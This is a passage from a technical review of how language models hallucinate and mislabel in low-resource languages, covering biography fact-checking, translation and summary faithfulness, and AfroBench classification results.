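Every model does worst in Icelandic, and 60% of the smallest model's Icelandic answers contain at least one flagged token. These figures are not corrected for the classifier's errors. In English, the classifier flagged at most 1–3% of tokens, so false alarms can affect no more than that. It flagged more in Icelandic, so false alarms could affect more tokens there. The classifier labelled about 90% of test cases correctly in Danish and German, but Thoresen and Smart give no figure for Icelandic and warn that the classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. The Icelandic rates could well be too high, though it would take a lot of false alarms to produce a gap this large in all five models.

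### Biographies split into claims

Older work on long answers mostly uses FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 for English biographies. A language model splits a biography into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information. A search program finds relevant passages in the reference, usually Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support each claim. The score is the proportion of claims that are supported. A true claim counts as unsupported if the reference omits it.

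Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, applied it to six open models from the Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They asked the models for biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. They checked each biography against Wikipedia in the same language, and also checked an English translation of it against English Wikipedia.

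| Languages, by amount of web text | Supported by own Wikipedia (%) | Supported by English Wikipedia (%) | Claims per biography, English check |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3 | 71.8 | 82 |
| High (such as Spanish, Chinese) | 58.5 | 69.3 | 73 |
| Medium (such as Hindi, Persian) | 47.8 | 61.3 | 59 |
| Low (such as Tamil, Swahili) | 44.4 | 47.6 | 34 |

The last two columns imply that an English biography has about 59 supported claims and 23 unsupported ones, while a biography in a low-resource language has about 16 and 18. The low-resource biographies contain fewer unsupported claims, similar to what ul Islam and colleagues found for hallucinated tokens. However, the share of claims that are unsupported is nearly twice as large as in English, and the two studies differ on this point.

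Chataigner and colleagues discarded biographies in the wrong language, which left few in Javanese and Malay. This tends to raise the scores, because they cover only the cases in which a model wrote in the requested language. The researchers also reduced the score of any biography with fewer than ten claims, which probably lowers the figures for low-resource languages a little.

The gap between English and other languages varies a lot from model to model. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked models for biographies of national leaders in nine languages, translated the biographies into English and checked them against English Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 scored 57% in English and 12% in Bengali. GPT-4 scored 62% in English and 58% in Bengali, and did as well in Swahili as in English.

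The scores follow script more closely than the amount of text available in each language. In all eight models in the study, every language written in the Latin alphabet, including Swahili, scored at least as high as Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4 scored only 49% in Chinese, which has far more text than Swahili. A name in Latin letters may help a model find what it learned from English pages, though the study did not test this. Script can't be the general explanation, since Icelandic uses the Latin alphabet and Sindhi does not.

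### Why the rates disagree

The data support two causes of the disagreement, the reference and the checking program. The other explanations are either untested or too weak to account for it.

#### The reference

The best evidence on how the choice of reference source affects these estimates comes from *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (2024). Vu, Krumdick and colleagues hired native speakers to check claims from 32 biographies per language, first against one Wikipedia page in that language and then against the whole internet.

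| Claims supported (%) | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Wikipedia page | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4, internet | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, Wikipedia page | 75.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0, internet | 82.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

When GPT-4's Bengali claims are checked against Wikipedia, 39% look invented. Only 2.5% do when they are checked against the whole internet, and the gap between Bengali and Spanish disappears. Nearly all of the claims that looked invented were true but missing from short Bengali Wikipedia pages.

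The scores leave out biographies that miss the subject, so they don't reflect GPT-4's lower reliability in Bengali than in Spanish. In a larger set of 100 biographies per language, Vu and colleagues classed 29 of GPT-4's Bengali biographies as irrelevant, compared with one in Spanish. GPT-4 declined to answer in 3 cases in Bengali and 27 in Spanish. When it lacked the knowledge, it usually admitted this in Spanish but usually wrote something irrelevant in Bengali.

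The same mechanism appears in the results of Chataigner and colleagues. Replacing English Wikipedia with the language's own lowers the score by 13.5 points in the medium group, so thin references inflate the gap there. In the low group, the score drops by only 3.2 points. Even with English Wikipedia as the reference for every language, the low group scores 24 points below English. Many of the 485 people are American, so English Wikipedia should cover them well, and missing pages are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

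By contrast, ul Islam and colleagues used only articles of at least 2,000 characters from well-edited parts of Wikipedia, and excluded any with a warning that it was unfinished or unverified. This filter removes the poor references that lower FActScore in small languages, which is a good reason to expect smaller differences between languages in their data. However, they did not measure the filter's effect by running the test without it.

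#### The checking program

Detectors and claim checkers also make more mistakes outside English, and these can make scores too high or too low. Vu and colleagues found that Mistral, used as a checker, came close to the human scores in Spanish and Arabic but scored Bengali far too low. GPT-4 gave scores that were too high in all three languages, often because it relied on its own knowledge instead of the supplied page. Chataigner and colleagues used a Mistral model as their checker, so their scores against Bengali Wikipedia are suspect. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) reports that FActScore fell 7.8% below human judgments when its claims and references were in Chinese, a language with plenty of text.

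Methods for detecting invented content have been validated least in low-resource languages, where validation matters most. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) describes PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages that uses natural errors from 24 models rather than artificial ones like those in mFAVA. GPT-4o marked the errors, but people checked its labels on only 100 samples, all in English. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes a detector that scored 98.4% in English and 96.2% in French on one test of Mistral 7B, but did less well in Bangla and struggled most in Amharic. A correction based on recall can allow for such a decline, as in Hebrew, but only if the recall estimate is accurate. Thoresen and Smart made no correction for Icelandic. Errors in checking can therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the data don't show whether the true Icelandic rate is close to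 the Danish one or much higher.

#### Short and vague answers

Vague answers might help explain the flat pattern in ul Islam and colleagues' data. Shafayat and colleagues point out that FActScore gives "attended a renowned university" the same credit as "attended MIT", and the earlier mpox test showed how general answers can lower a hallucination rate. Length alone does not explain the pattern, because ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between length and hallucination rate across languages (−0.05).

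Answers with similar scores can also differ in how many claims they contain. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares two ways of further training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on Hindi statements. Both raised the share of correct claims in the model's Hindi biographies by a similar amount, but one led the model to make far fewer claims per person, and fewer correct ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) recommends also measuring factual recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer covers.

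Sindhi answers may have a low hallucination rate because they contain little information. When ul Islam and colleagues checked the quality of 60 German and Arabic answers from Aya 23 8B, they found that 10% repeated words or sentences and 5% were admissions of ignorance. A detector would find little to flag in either kind. If such answers are more common in Sindhi, they would lower its rate, but this is conjecture.

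#### Tokens or answers

Hallucination rates differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by token or by answer. For Qwen3 0.6B in Danish, the rate is 17% by token and 52% by answer. But all five models rank the four languages in Thoresen and Smart's table in the same order by either unit, so the choice of unit can't explain why the models do badly in Icelandic and well in Sindhi.

Measuring the share of answers with no factual errors should, if anything, favour languages in which models give shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 60% of ten-claim answers will have no errors, compared with 77% of five-claim answers. Even so, *CCL-XCoT* (2025), which uses this measure, reports that 85% of answers are free of hallucination in English and 24% in low-resource languages.

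#### Token inflation

Thoresen and Smart suggest that their token rates may be too high in Icelandic because tokenizers cut its words into more pieces. This would raise the rate only if wrong words split into more pieces than correct ones, which could happen with rare names. If every word splits into twice as many tokens, the flagged tokens and the total both double, so the rate stays the same.

False alarms affect the answer rate more than the token rate, because each extra token is another chance of one. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, about 10% of ten-token answers would contain one, as would 22% of 25-token answers. That false alarms inflate the Icelandic results remains a conjecture, with little sign of it in the table. If they did, the gap with English should be wider by answer than by token, but for every model the ratio of the Icelandic rate to the English rate is no larger by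 answer. Cogito 70B's Icelandic rate, for example, is 7.5 times its English rate by token and about six times by answer. These ratios are rough because the English rates are small and rounded.

#### Model size

Larger models generally hallucinate less. In Thoresen and Smart's test, the gap between Icelandic and English, counted by token, is 33 points for Qwen3 0.6B and 13 to 18 points for the four larger models. Gemma 3 12B, which is not much bigger than the largest models ul Islam and colleagues tested, still has a gap of 18 points. Size therefore affects the rates but does not explain why one study finds a language gap and another doesn't. The proprietary models whose scores these studies compare across languages, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates can't be applied to the 2026 models that score almost equally across languages on Global MMLU.

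#### Different questions

Another possible cause is that ul Islam and colleagues asked different questions in each language. They took each language's questions from its own Wikipedia, aiming for about 1,000 articles, but got 999 in Hebrew and only 519 in Sindhi. The articles that pass a quality filter in a small Wikipedia may cover better-known subjects, which would make the Sindhi questions easier. Datta and colleagues, who asked short questions about places, and Chataigner and colleagues, who used biographies, kept the subjects the same across languages, and both found large drops. To test whether models invent less in Sindhi than in Hebrew, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both and have speakers of each language check the answers against other sources as well as Wikipedia.

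## Translation and summarisation, where output can be checked against a source

A translation or summary can be checked against its source text, which should support everything in it. Thin Wikipedia pages distorted the scores of biographies, but they don't affect this check. The checker must understand both texts, however, which is difficult when one of them is in Dinka or Kashmiri.

A translation of "The clinic opens at eight on Monday" can add something ("and treatment is free"), leave something out (the day), repeat a phrase over and over, or be about another subject. Someone who knows both languages can mark these errors word by word.

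It is harder to tell an invented word from a misread one. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, gave professional translators a rule for this. They looked for any source word that was related in meaning to the suspect word, even if only by general category, or that could plausibly have led to it. If they found none, the suspect word was a hallucination. By this rule, "nine" instead of "eight" is a mistranslation, while "free" is a hallucination. A hallucination was partial if it covered at least three words, and full if it covered all but one or two words of the translation.

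### Rates in 2023

Earlier studies of hallucinated translations had mostly used small models trained on one pair of high-resource languages. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) covered more than 100 translation directions (English to Tamil is one direction, Tamil to English another). They mainly tested M2M-100, a family of translation-only models with 418 million to 12 billion parameters, but also included SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100.

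Two programs flagged the hallucinations. One estimated how much each translation depended on the source rather than on the words the model had already written, and flagged those that hardly depended on the source. The other looked for four-word sequences that the translation repeated more often than the source did. The table covers 64 directions into and out of English.

| Translations flagged as hallucinated (%) | Low-resource, mean | Low-resource, median | Medium, mean | High, mean |
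|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418M | 15.2 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| M2M-100, 1.2B | 12.5 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| M2M-100, 12B | 11.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0 |
| SMaLL100, 330M | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The low-resource means are far above the medians because a few directions had extremely high hallucination rates, so few languages have a rate near the mean. For the 1.2B model, the mean was 12.5%, but half of the 16 low-resource directions had rates of about 1.4% or less, so the other half must have averaged more than 23%.

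SMaLL100 hallucinated much less than the model it learned from, although it is a fraction of the size. It was trained on the same number of sentences for every translation direction, so high-resource languages did not dominate, and the part that produces the translation is unusually small. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that this design makes it rely more on the source. Its translations were not necessarily better, but the result suggests that high hallucination rates in low-resource languages depend partly on how developers train a model and partly on how much text exists.

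Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English than into it. The smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of translations into English. For the largest model, the rate out of English was 3.2%, and the overall averages imply a rate of about 2.5% into English. The extra parameters roughly halved the rate out of English but did not reduce the rate into English. Larger models may therefore be better at generating text in languages such as Tamil or Zulu without being better at interpreting it.

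More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for toxic hallucinations in the web pages used to build the training data. Medical text about COVID-19 did not produce consistently higher hallucination rates than Wikipedia text.

ChatGPT was the only instruction-tuned model in the study. Its rates are not comparable with those of the other models, because the program that measures dependence on the source needs access to a model's internal workings. The researchers instead added small flaws, such as spelling mistakes, to English sentences and counted how often a good translation turned into a very bad one. This happened in 0.06% of cases for low-resource languages and 0.18% for medium-resource ones. The rate for low-resource languages is probably lower because the test used only sentences that every model had translated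 acceptably at first, which left out those on which ChatGPT had already failed. When ChatGPT did fail, it tended to write in the wrong language, add text or reply that it could not translate the sentence.

Dale and colleagues had people mark errors in translations across 18 language directions. The translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of the translation model NLLB-200, and the low-resource languages were Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. In every direction, at least 3% of the translations contained a hallucination and at least 17% an omission. The researchers deliberately picked many translations that automatic measures had rated as suspect, so these rates don't reflect everyday use, and the comparison between directions is more useful. Low-resource languages had more hallucinations than high-resource ones. They also had more in translations out of English than into it, while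 high-resource languages showed the reverse.

### Newer models in large languages

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* that leading language models now hallucinate in close to 0% of cases on older test sets, including the one from *HalOmi*. They therefore built a harder test set, HalloMTBench, with a broader definition of hallucination. The definition has two classes, each with two types. The first class covers translations that depart from the source, and the second covers those that ignore the instruction. Older translation models did not take instructions.

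| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction | Untranslated | Asked to put a casual English message into Chinese, the model tidies up the English |
| Ignores the instruction | Wrong language | Asked for Japanese, the model translates a heading about small arms into Chinese |
| Departs from the source | Addition | "I got" a television box becomes "I bought" it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site |
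| Departs from the source | Repetition | In a description of a hotel, the model writes one Chinese character again and again |

In one study, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated about 4 million English sentences into 11 languages, with 370,000 sentences for each language. Three other models judged the roughly 16 million translations. Linguists then checked those that at least two of the three had flagged and confirmed 5,435 hallucinations. About two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were in the wrong language, while 69% of those from Qwen3-Max added content that was not in the source.

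Wu and colleagues then gave the source sentences of these 5,435 cases to 17 models. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33%, and Seed-X-PPO, a 7B translation model from ByteDance, had the highest, at 84%.

These rates are far higher than a user would see, because the test contains only sentences on which some model had already failed. It can show which models share those weaknesses, but not how often a model fails in ordinary use. The verified cases make up about 0.03% of the original 16 million translations. The true rate may be higher, since the judges could have missed some, but even for texts under 50 characters, the worst group, the flagged share was only about 0.24%.

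Even the ranking is questionable, because two of the judges in this second round, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also tested and came second and third. The judges agreed with the linguists on 94–100% of cases, depending on the type. But judges had already flagged all of these cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often they raise false alarms. The published example of output in the wrong language may be a false alarm, because the model's phrase for "small arms" is also the usual Japanese term, and the dates that follow it look the same in Chinese and Japanese. The two languages are hard to tell apart in short texts, which could explain part of these texts' higher rate.

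The 11 target languages, which include Arabic, French, Korean and Vietnamese, all have plenty of text. In the wrong-language cases, the models mixed up similar languages that they handle well, for example by writing Spanish instead of Portuguese. This is a different problem from having little ability in a language such as Kanuri. The number of cases varied twentyfold, from 51 in Chinese to 1,025 in Portuguese, so results for one high-resource language don't reliably predict results even for another.

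### Newer models in small languages

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested machine translation on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health, in 36 languages. They compared Google's and Microsoft's translation services with several language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they gave no worked examples.

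The language models failed most visibly in Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, usually citing limited knowledge of Dinka. Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the sentences to be translated into Dinka and 79% of those into Kanuri. GPT-5.4 produced output in Dinka, but it scored 3.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Google's guide to BLEU describes scores below 10 as almost useless.

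Bansal and colleagues count a language as supported if a model usually returns a translation. By that measure, GPT-5.4 supports Dinka and Claude, which refuses to translate it, does not. The measure can therefore favour a model that invents text over one that refuses, even though a refusal would be more useful to a nurse with a Dinka-speaking patient.

The invented translations are often fluent. GPT-5.4 translated a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini seems to have recognised one word in a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama, and wrote about the Panama Papers. In a Dinka sentence about drive-in testing, it added that the people tested were remembered in prayer. It also translated a Fulfulde sentence about "measures" for quantifying mortality as a claim that people use "tricks" to inflate the death toll. Under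 the rule in *HalOmi*, "tricks" would probably count as a mistranslation rather than a hallucination, because it is somewhat related in meaning to "measures". For a public health agency, this error is at least as damaging as the invented remark about fingers and toes.

In the study, four people compared samples of the English translations with the original English, so they did not need to know the source languages. They scored each translation from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a critical error, such as a hallucination or incomprehensible or dangerously misleading text. The study does not count hallucinations separately.

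| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, into English | Average score | Critical errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.8 | 0–2 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 3.7 | 7 |
| Lingala | 3.6 | 7 |
| Dinka | 1.8 | 38–60 |

The ranges for Hindi and Dinka come from four people separately judging the same 42 sentences. Even the lowest figure for Dinka is more than five times the rate for Lingala. As in 2023, most of the variation is within the category "low-resource". The results understate what the best models can do, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small and cheap, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off.

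This way of checking works only for translation into English, the easier direction. For the other direction, *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports human ratings on a five-point scale. The strongest competing systems averaged 2.69 from low-resource into higher-resource languages but only 1.61 in the opposite direction, and often failed to produce a meaningful translation. OMT-LLaMA, a new model trained for 1,600 languages, averaged 3.26 and 2.99, so specialised training removed most of the gap between the directions. The ratings measure overall quality and do not separate invented text from poor wording, but with an average of 1.61, few of the translations can have been faithful.

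Specialised training also helped in *Ibom NLP* (2025), a study of minority languages in Nigeria. Native speakers rated translations of 50 test sentences from Anaang and Efik into English. They gave an M2M-100 model with further training in these languages scores more than 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given ten worked examples. M2M-100 models hallucinated often in 2023, so a model's results in one low-resource language may not predict its results in another, especially after retraining.

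### Detecting hallucinated translations

If hallucinations are rare but serious, a program that flags them would let a translator check only the suspect sentences. Dale and colleagues compared several such programs. They measured how often each program, given two translations, correctly ranked them by the severity of their hallucinations, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.89 for high-resource translation directions and 0.79 for low-resource ones.

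Some methods declined more than others. Most of those that use a separate model to compare the meaning of the source and the translation got much worse in low-resource languages, because the separate model had also seen little text in those languages. One of these, which checks whether each text implies the other, did little better than guessing. The probability that the translation model assigned to its own output was a more stable measure, and it requires no second model. BLASER-QE, which builds on a sentence-comparison model for a very large number of languages, was the exception among the separate models. It matched the best methods in high-resource translation directions and beat them in low-resource ones.

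General language models have since improved on this, though mainly where detection was already easier. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages*, tested them in 16 translation directions. They scored each method by the correlation between its predicted labels and the true ones, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In high-resource languages, Llama 3 70B beat the previous best method by as much as 0.16. In low-resource languages, Claude Sonnet beat the other language models by an average of 0.03, and the advantage over older methods was smaller.

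A detector for Sinhala, the majority language of Sri Lanka, has a much higher published score, an AUROC of 0.970. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) trained the detector, a small model, on English translations of Sinhala sentences, half of which they had altered by program. The program swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subject and object, or had a translation model rewrite the sentence loosely.

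This does not mean that detection is now better in Sinhala than in German, because the errors are artificial and some are visible without the source. A version of the detector that never saw the Sinhala text still scored 0.850. The full detector does use the source, though. Its score fell to about 0.5 when the researchers removed the Sinhala text or replaced it with another sentence.

False alarms are the more practical difficulty. The detector flagged 4.5% of the correct translations in the test. As with the detector for 30 languages, its flags are less reliable when real errors are rare. If 1% of translations were hallucinated, fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

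False alarms also complicate the study's comparison of eight translation systems. The detector flagged 51 of 1,485 translations from the 600M version of NLLB-200 and 70 from a larger version. At a rate of 4.5%, false alarms alone would produce about 67 flags, so these counts are no evidence that either system hallucinates. False alarms are probably more common in real translations, because the detector often flags synonyms. OPUS-MT, an older system, had 433 flags, which are harder to attribute to false alarms, but no one checked how many were right. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke treat the counts as a sign of relative risk, not as error rates.

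### Summaries

Summaries need a different rule because they are supposed to leave things out. The instructions in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits details or uses broader terms, as long as it keeps the original meaning. Summaries are also harder to check than translations, because one sentence may draw on several parts of a long article.

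Researchers often use a language model to judge outputs, and the results can depend heavily on which model they choose. In *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same 1,000 Bangla summaries. GPT-5.2 flagged hallucinations in none of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged them in 25.5%.

Five of the researchers then checked 200 of the summaries without knowing which judge had given which verdict. The judges had disagreed on half of these. The researchers' labels for hallucination matched Claude's in 82% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 41%. Since GPT-5.2 had flagged nothing, the 41% match implies that the researchers found invented content in about 59% of the sample. That can't be the rate for all 1,000 summaries, because disputed cases are over-represented in the sample, but the true rate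 is clearly well above zero. The published average of the two judges, 12.8%, therefore has little meaning, because GPT-5.2's verdicts are so clearly wrong. GPT-4 was similarly lenient when it checked claims in Bengali biographies.

The summaries came from a small, 110-million-parameter model trained specifically to summarise Bangla, so the study is better evidence about the judges than about how often a current instruction-tuned model invents things in a summary.

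Model judges will probably do worse in languages smaller than Bangla. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) found that a model's ability to judge faithfulness in a language follows its general ability in that language. The models most likely to invent content in Khmer are therefore also among the worst at detecting it.

Some failures are obvious without a judge. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025) asked several open models to summarise news articles. Two older models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, often answered in English, especially when the article was in a script such as Amharic, Georgian or Khmer. Some of these answers were plausible summaries, but others were apologies or requests for the article, which the model had already been given.

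Smaller models trained on summaries in many languages beat the zero-shot models on most measures in that study. However, the study's main scores measure similarity to a reference summary, and a summary with one invented date can still score well. *BanglaSummEval* (2026) measures factual consistency by comparing answers to questions about the source and the summary. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.69, but the test used 300 human-written summaries, so it remains unclear how well the method detects what models invent.

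## Classification without examples: invalid labels and collapse onto one label

Classification should be easier to score than translation or summarisation. The model is asked to pick from a short list of labels, such as positive, negative and neutral, and people have already labelled the test texts, so its answers can be scored without a judge who reads Khmer or Bangla. A conventional classifier can only output one of the listed labels, but an instruction-tuned model generates text, which may not contain any of them.

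### From free text to a label

To get a label from a model, researchers either use a script to find an allowed label in its written reply or compare the probabilities it assigns to each label as a continuation of the prompt. Comparing probabilities always produces a valid label, but companies often restrict access to them, so tests of proprietary models usually have to rely on written replies.

Suppose a Hausa film review means "Too long, but I would watch it again", and annotators labelled it positive. The model receives an English prompt to reply with only one of the three labels. A strict scoring script accepts only a bare label, while a lenient one searches the whole reply for a label.

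| Reply | Strict script | Lenient script |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | correct | correct |
| The Hausa word for "positive" | invalid | invalid |
| "Positive, since the writer would watch it again" | invalid | correct |
| "Not negative overall, so positive" | invalid | invalid (two labels) |
| "Mixed" | invalid | invalid |
| "Neutral" | wrong | wrong |

The replies in the first four rows all give the right sentiment, but the strict script marks only one of them correct. "Neutral" is an ordinary mistake, unless the model gives that label to nearly every review. A real reply can use an invalid label and also choose the wrong category. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "abuse" when asked to label a Yoruba tweet that called Igbo people brainless. The allowed labels were "abusive", "hate" and "neutral", and the correct one was "hate" because the insult was aimed at an ethnic group.

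Most studies count invalid answers as wrong, so an accuracy figure is a product of two things:

accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

A model scores 60% accuracy if all its answers are valid and 60% are right, or if 75% are valid and 80% of those are right. If the share of valid answers differs between two languages, part of the accuracy gap comes from the format of the replies.

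### How often answers are invalid

Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, tested GPT-4 and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse) on tweets, Bible sentences and commands to voice assistants. The models tended to explain their choice at length even when instructed not to, so the researchers used Instructor, a software library for getting replies in a fixed structure. All four models still sometimes wrote more than a label, and some of the open ones did so in up to 10% of cases.

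The 10% figure combines eight languages, including English, German and Spanish, and most of them have plenty of text. It shows that invalid answers are common even in languages that the models handle well, but it doesn't measure how much more common they are in Hausa.

In a low-resource language, a score below guessing at least gives a minimum. If the valid answers are right at least as often as guesses would be, then:

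minimum share of invalid answers = 1 − (accuracy ÷ accuracy of guessing)

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1% in Amharic on OpenAI's four-option science questions, so by this formula at least 76% of its answers were invalid. Its score of 26.1% in Hausa gives no such minimum, because the model could have reached it by guessing, by repeating one option, or by giving valid answers to a third of the questions and getting most of those right.

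### AfroBench, by task and model

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) is a much broader test, covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. Five of the tasks classify whole texts. For each of these, the researchers wrote five prompts, with English instructions and the text in the African language, and reported each model's best result. The table shows averages over the languages in each task.

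| Score (out of 100) | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Hate speech | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (AfroXLMR) | 72.1 | 74.4 | 93.7 | 77.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 74.8 | 74.0 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.3 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Aya-101 13B | 63.4 | 70.3 | 42.4 | 31.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.4 | 62.4 | 33.0 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.2 | 57.7 | 34.0 | 49.0 | 38.0 |
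| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 46.7 | 6.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 |
| AfroLlama 8B | 43.4 | 19.8 | 0.8 | 18.4 | 35.9 |

AfroXLMR is a small model trained on labelled examples of each task. Without any examples, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, roughly match it on topic classification and natural language inference. They do much worse on intent detection, where the model has to match a request such as "freeze my account" to one of 40 labels.

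In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy, and six of the ten open models in Ojo and colleagues' study scored 38% or less. They state that they scored classification by label probability, which rules out invalid labels. These models must therefore have been guessing or giving one label to nearly every pair. Accuracy alone can't show which, but counting how often each model chose each label would.

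The intent scores are harder to explain with that scoring method. Guessing among 40 labels gives 2.5%, and three open models scored lower, including AfroLlama at 0.8%. A model that has to choose an allowed label should not score below chance across 16 languages. The script probably scored written replies in this task, in which case at least two thirds of AfroLlama's replies were invalid.

Aya-101 scored 0.0 on both part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition, in 20 languages and with every prompt, although it was one of the better models at topic classification. The tagging task requires a list of word-and-tag pairs, and the named-entity task requires names separated by dollar signs. A model that tagged every word as a noun would score above zero, so the scoring script almost certainly could not parse any of Aya-101's answers. These zeros count towards Aya-101's published average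 over all tasks, which may make the model look weaker in African languages than it is.

Results also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 63.5 on hate speech with its best prompt but averaged 49.5 over all five. This 14-point difference is about as large as its shortfall against the trained classifier. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) likewise found bias and substantial instability when 17 models labelled Bangla hate speech without examples. Hate speech is especially hard to label because people disagree about it too.

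### When English scores fail

AfroBench-Lite is a smaller version of AfroBench, with seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. Ojo and colleagues have added newer models to it. Each cell gives the English score followed by the average for the African languages.

| English / African | Intent | Topic | Inference | Reading | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 / 28 | 83 / 64 | 71 / 41 | 94 / 49 | 70 / 36 |
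| Llama 3.1 70B | 85 / 37 | 88 / 62 | 60 / 38 | 93 / 45 | 76 / 41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80 / 55 | 87 / 74 | 66 / 51 | 93 / 62 | 74 / 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89 / 74 | 85 / 81 | 49 / 46 | 25 / 25 | 11 / 16 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 78 | 89 / 83 | 89 / 66 | 84 / 70 | 88 / 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88 / 83 | 87 / 85 | 87 / 67 | 63 / 57 | 81 / 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88 / 84 | 90 / 85 | 89 / 68 | 74 / 65 | 71 / 60 |

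Llama 4 scored 11.2% on MMLU in English, where each question has four options. Guessing on 500 questions would almost always give a score between 21% and 29%, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain the result. The same model scored 97.6% on English maths problems. If its valid MMLU answers were at least as accurate as guessing, at least 55% of its English answers were invalid. The true share is probably much higher. If 80% of its valid answers were right, 86% of all its answers were invalid.

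Its reading scores, 25.0% in English and 24.6% in African languages, probably have a similar cause. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 25% if the correct options were evenly spread. The table doesn't show whether the model repeated one option or the script parsed its replies incorrectly.

Other models seem to lose points in the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 scored well below Gemma 2 9B on reading in English, which is unlikely to reflect their actual ability. Azime and colleagues reprint another evaluation on the same dataset, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged at least 87% across the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, whereas it scored 63% in English on AfroBench-Lite. The difference most likely comes from prompts and scoring.

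These failures can make a model's performance look more equal across languages than it is. Llama 4 scores higher in African languages than in English on MMLU, but this is not evidence that it knows more in those languages. Over all seven tasks, its average is 11.7 points lower in African languages than in English, and without reading and MMLU the gap is 17.1 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the MMLU gap shrank from 25 points to 11 only because the English score fell by nearly 17 points, while the average for African languages fell by three.

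Gemma 2 9B has a gap of only 8.5 points on intent classification because its English score is half that of the older, smaller Gemma 1.1 7B.

The African averages show real differences too. GPT-4.1 sorts African texts by topic about as well as Llama 4 sorts English ones, and its intent score is more than twice that of Llama 3.1 70B. Ojo and colleagues also found that scores tend to rise with the amount of web text in a language, with Swahili (2.4 gigabytes) scoring highest and Wolof (5 megabytes) lowest.

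The results in the table are poor evidence about current models. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2025, although Azime and colleagues still used the results in their 2026 report. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, its models left only a small share of questions unanswered, which suggests that they now seldom fail to give a usable option, at least in the languages that Global MMLU covers.

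### What collapse looks like in the scores

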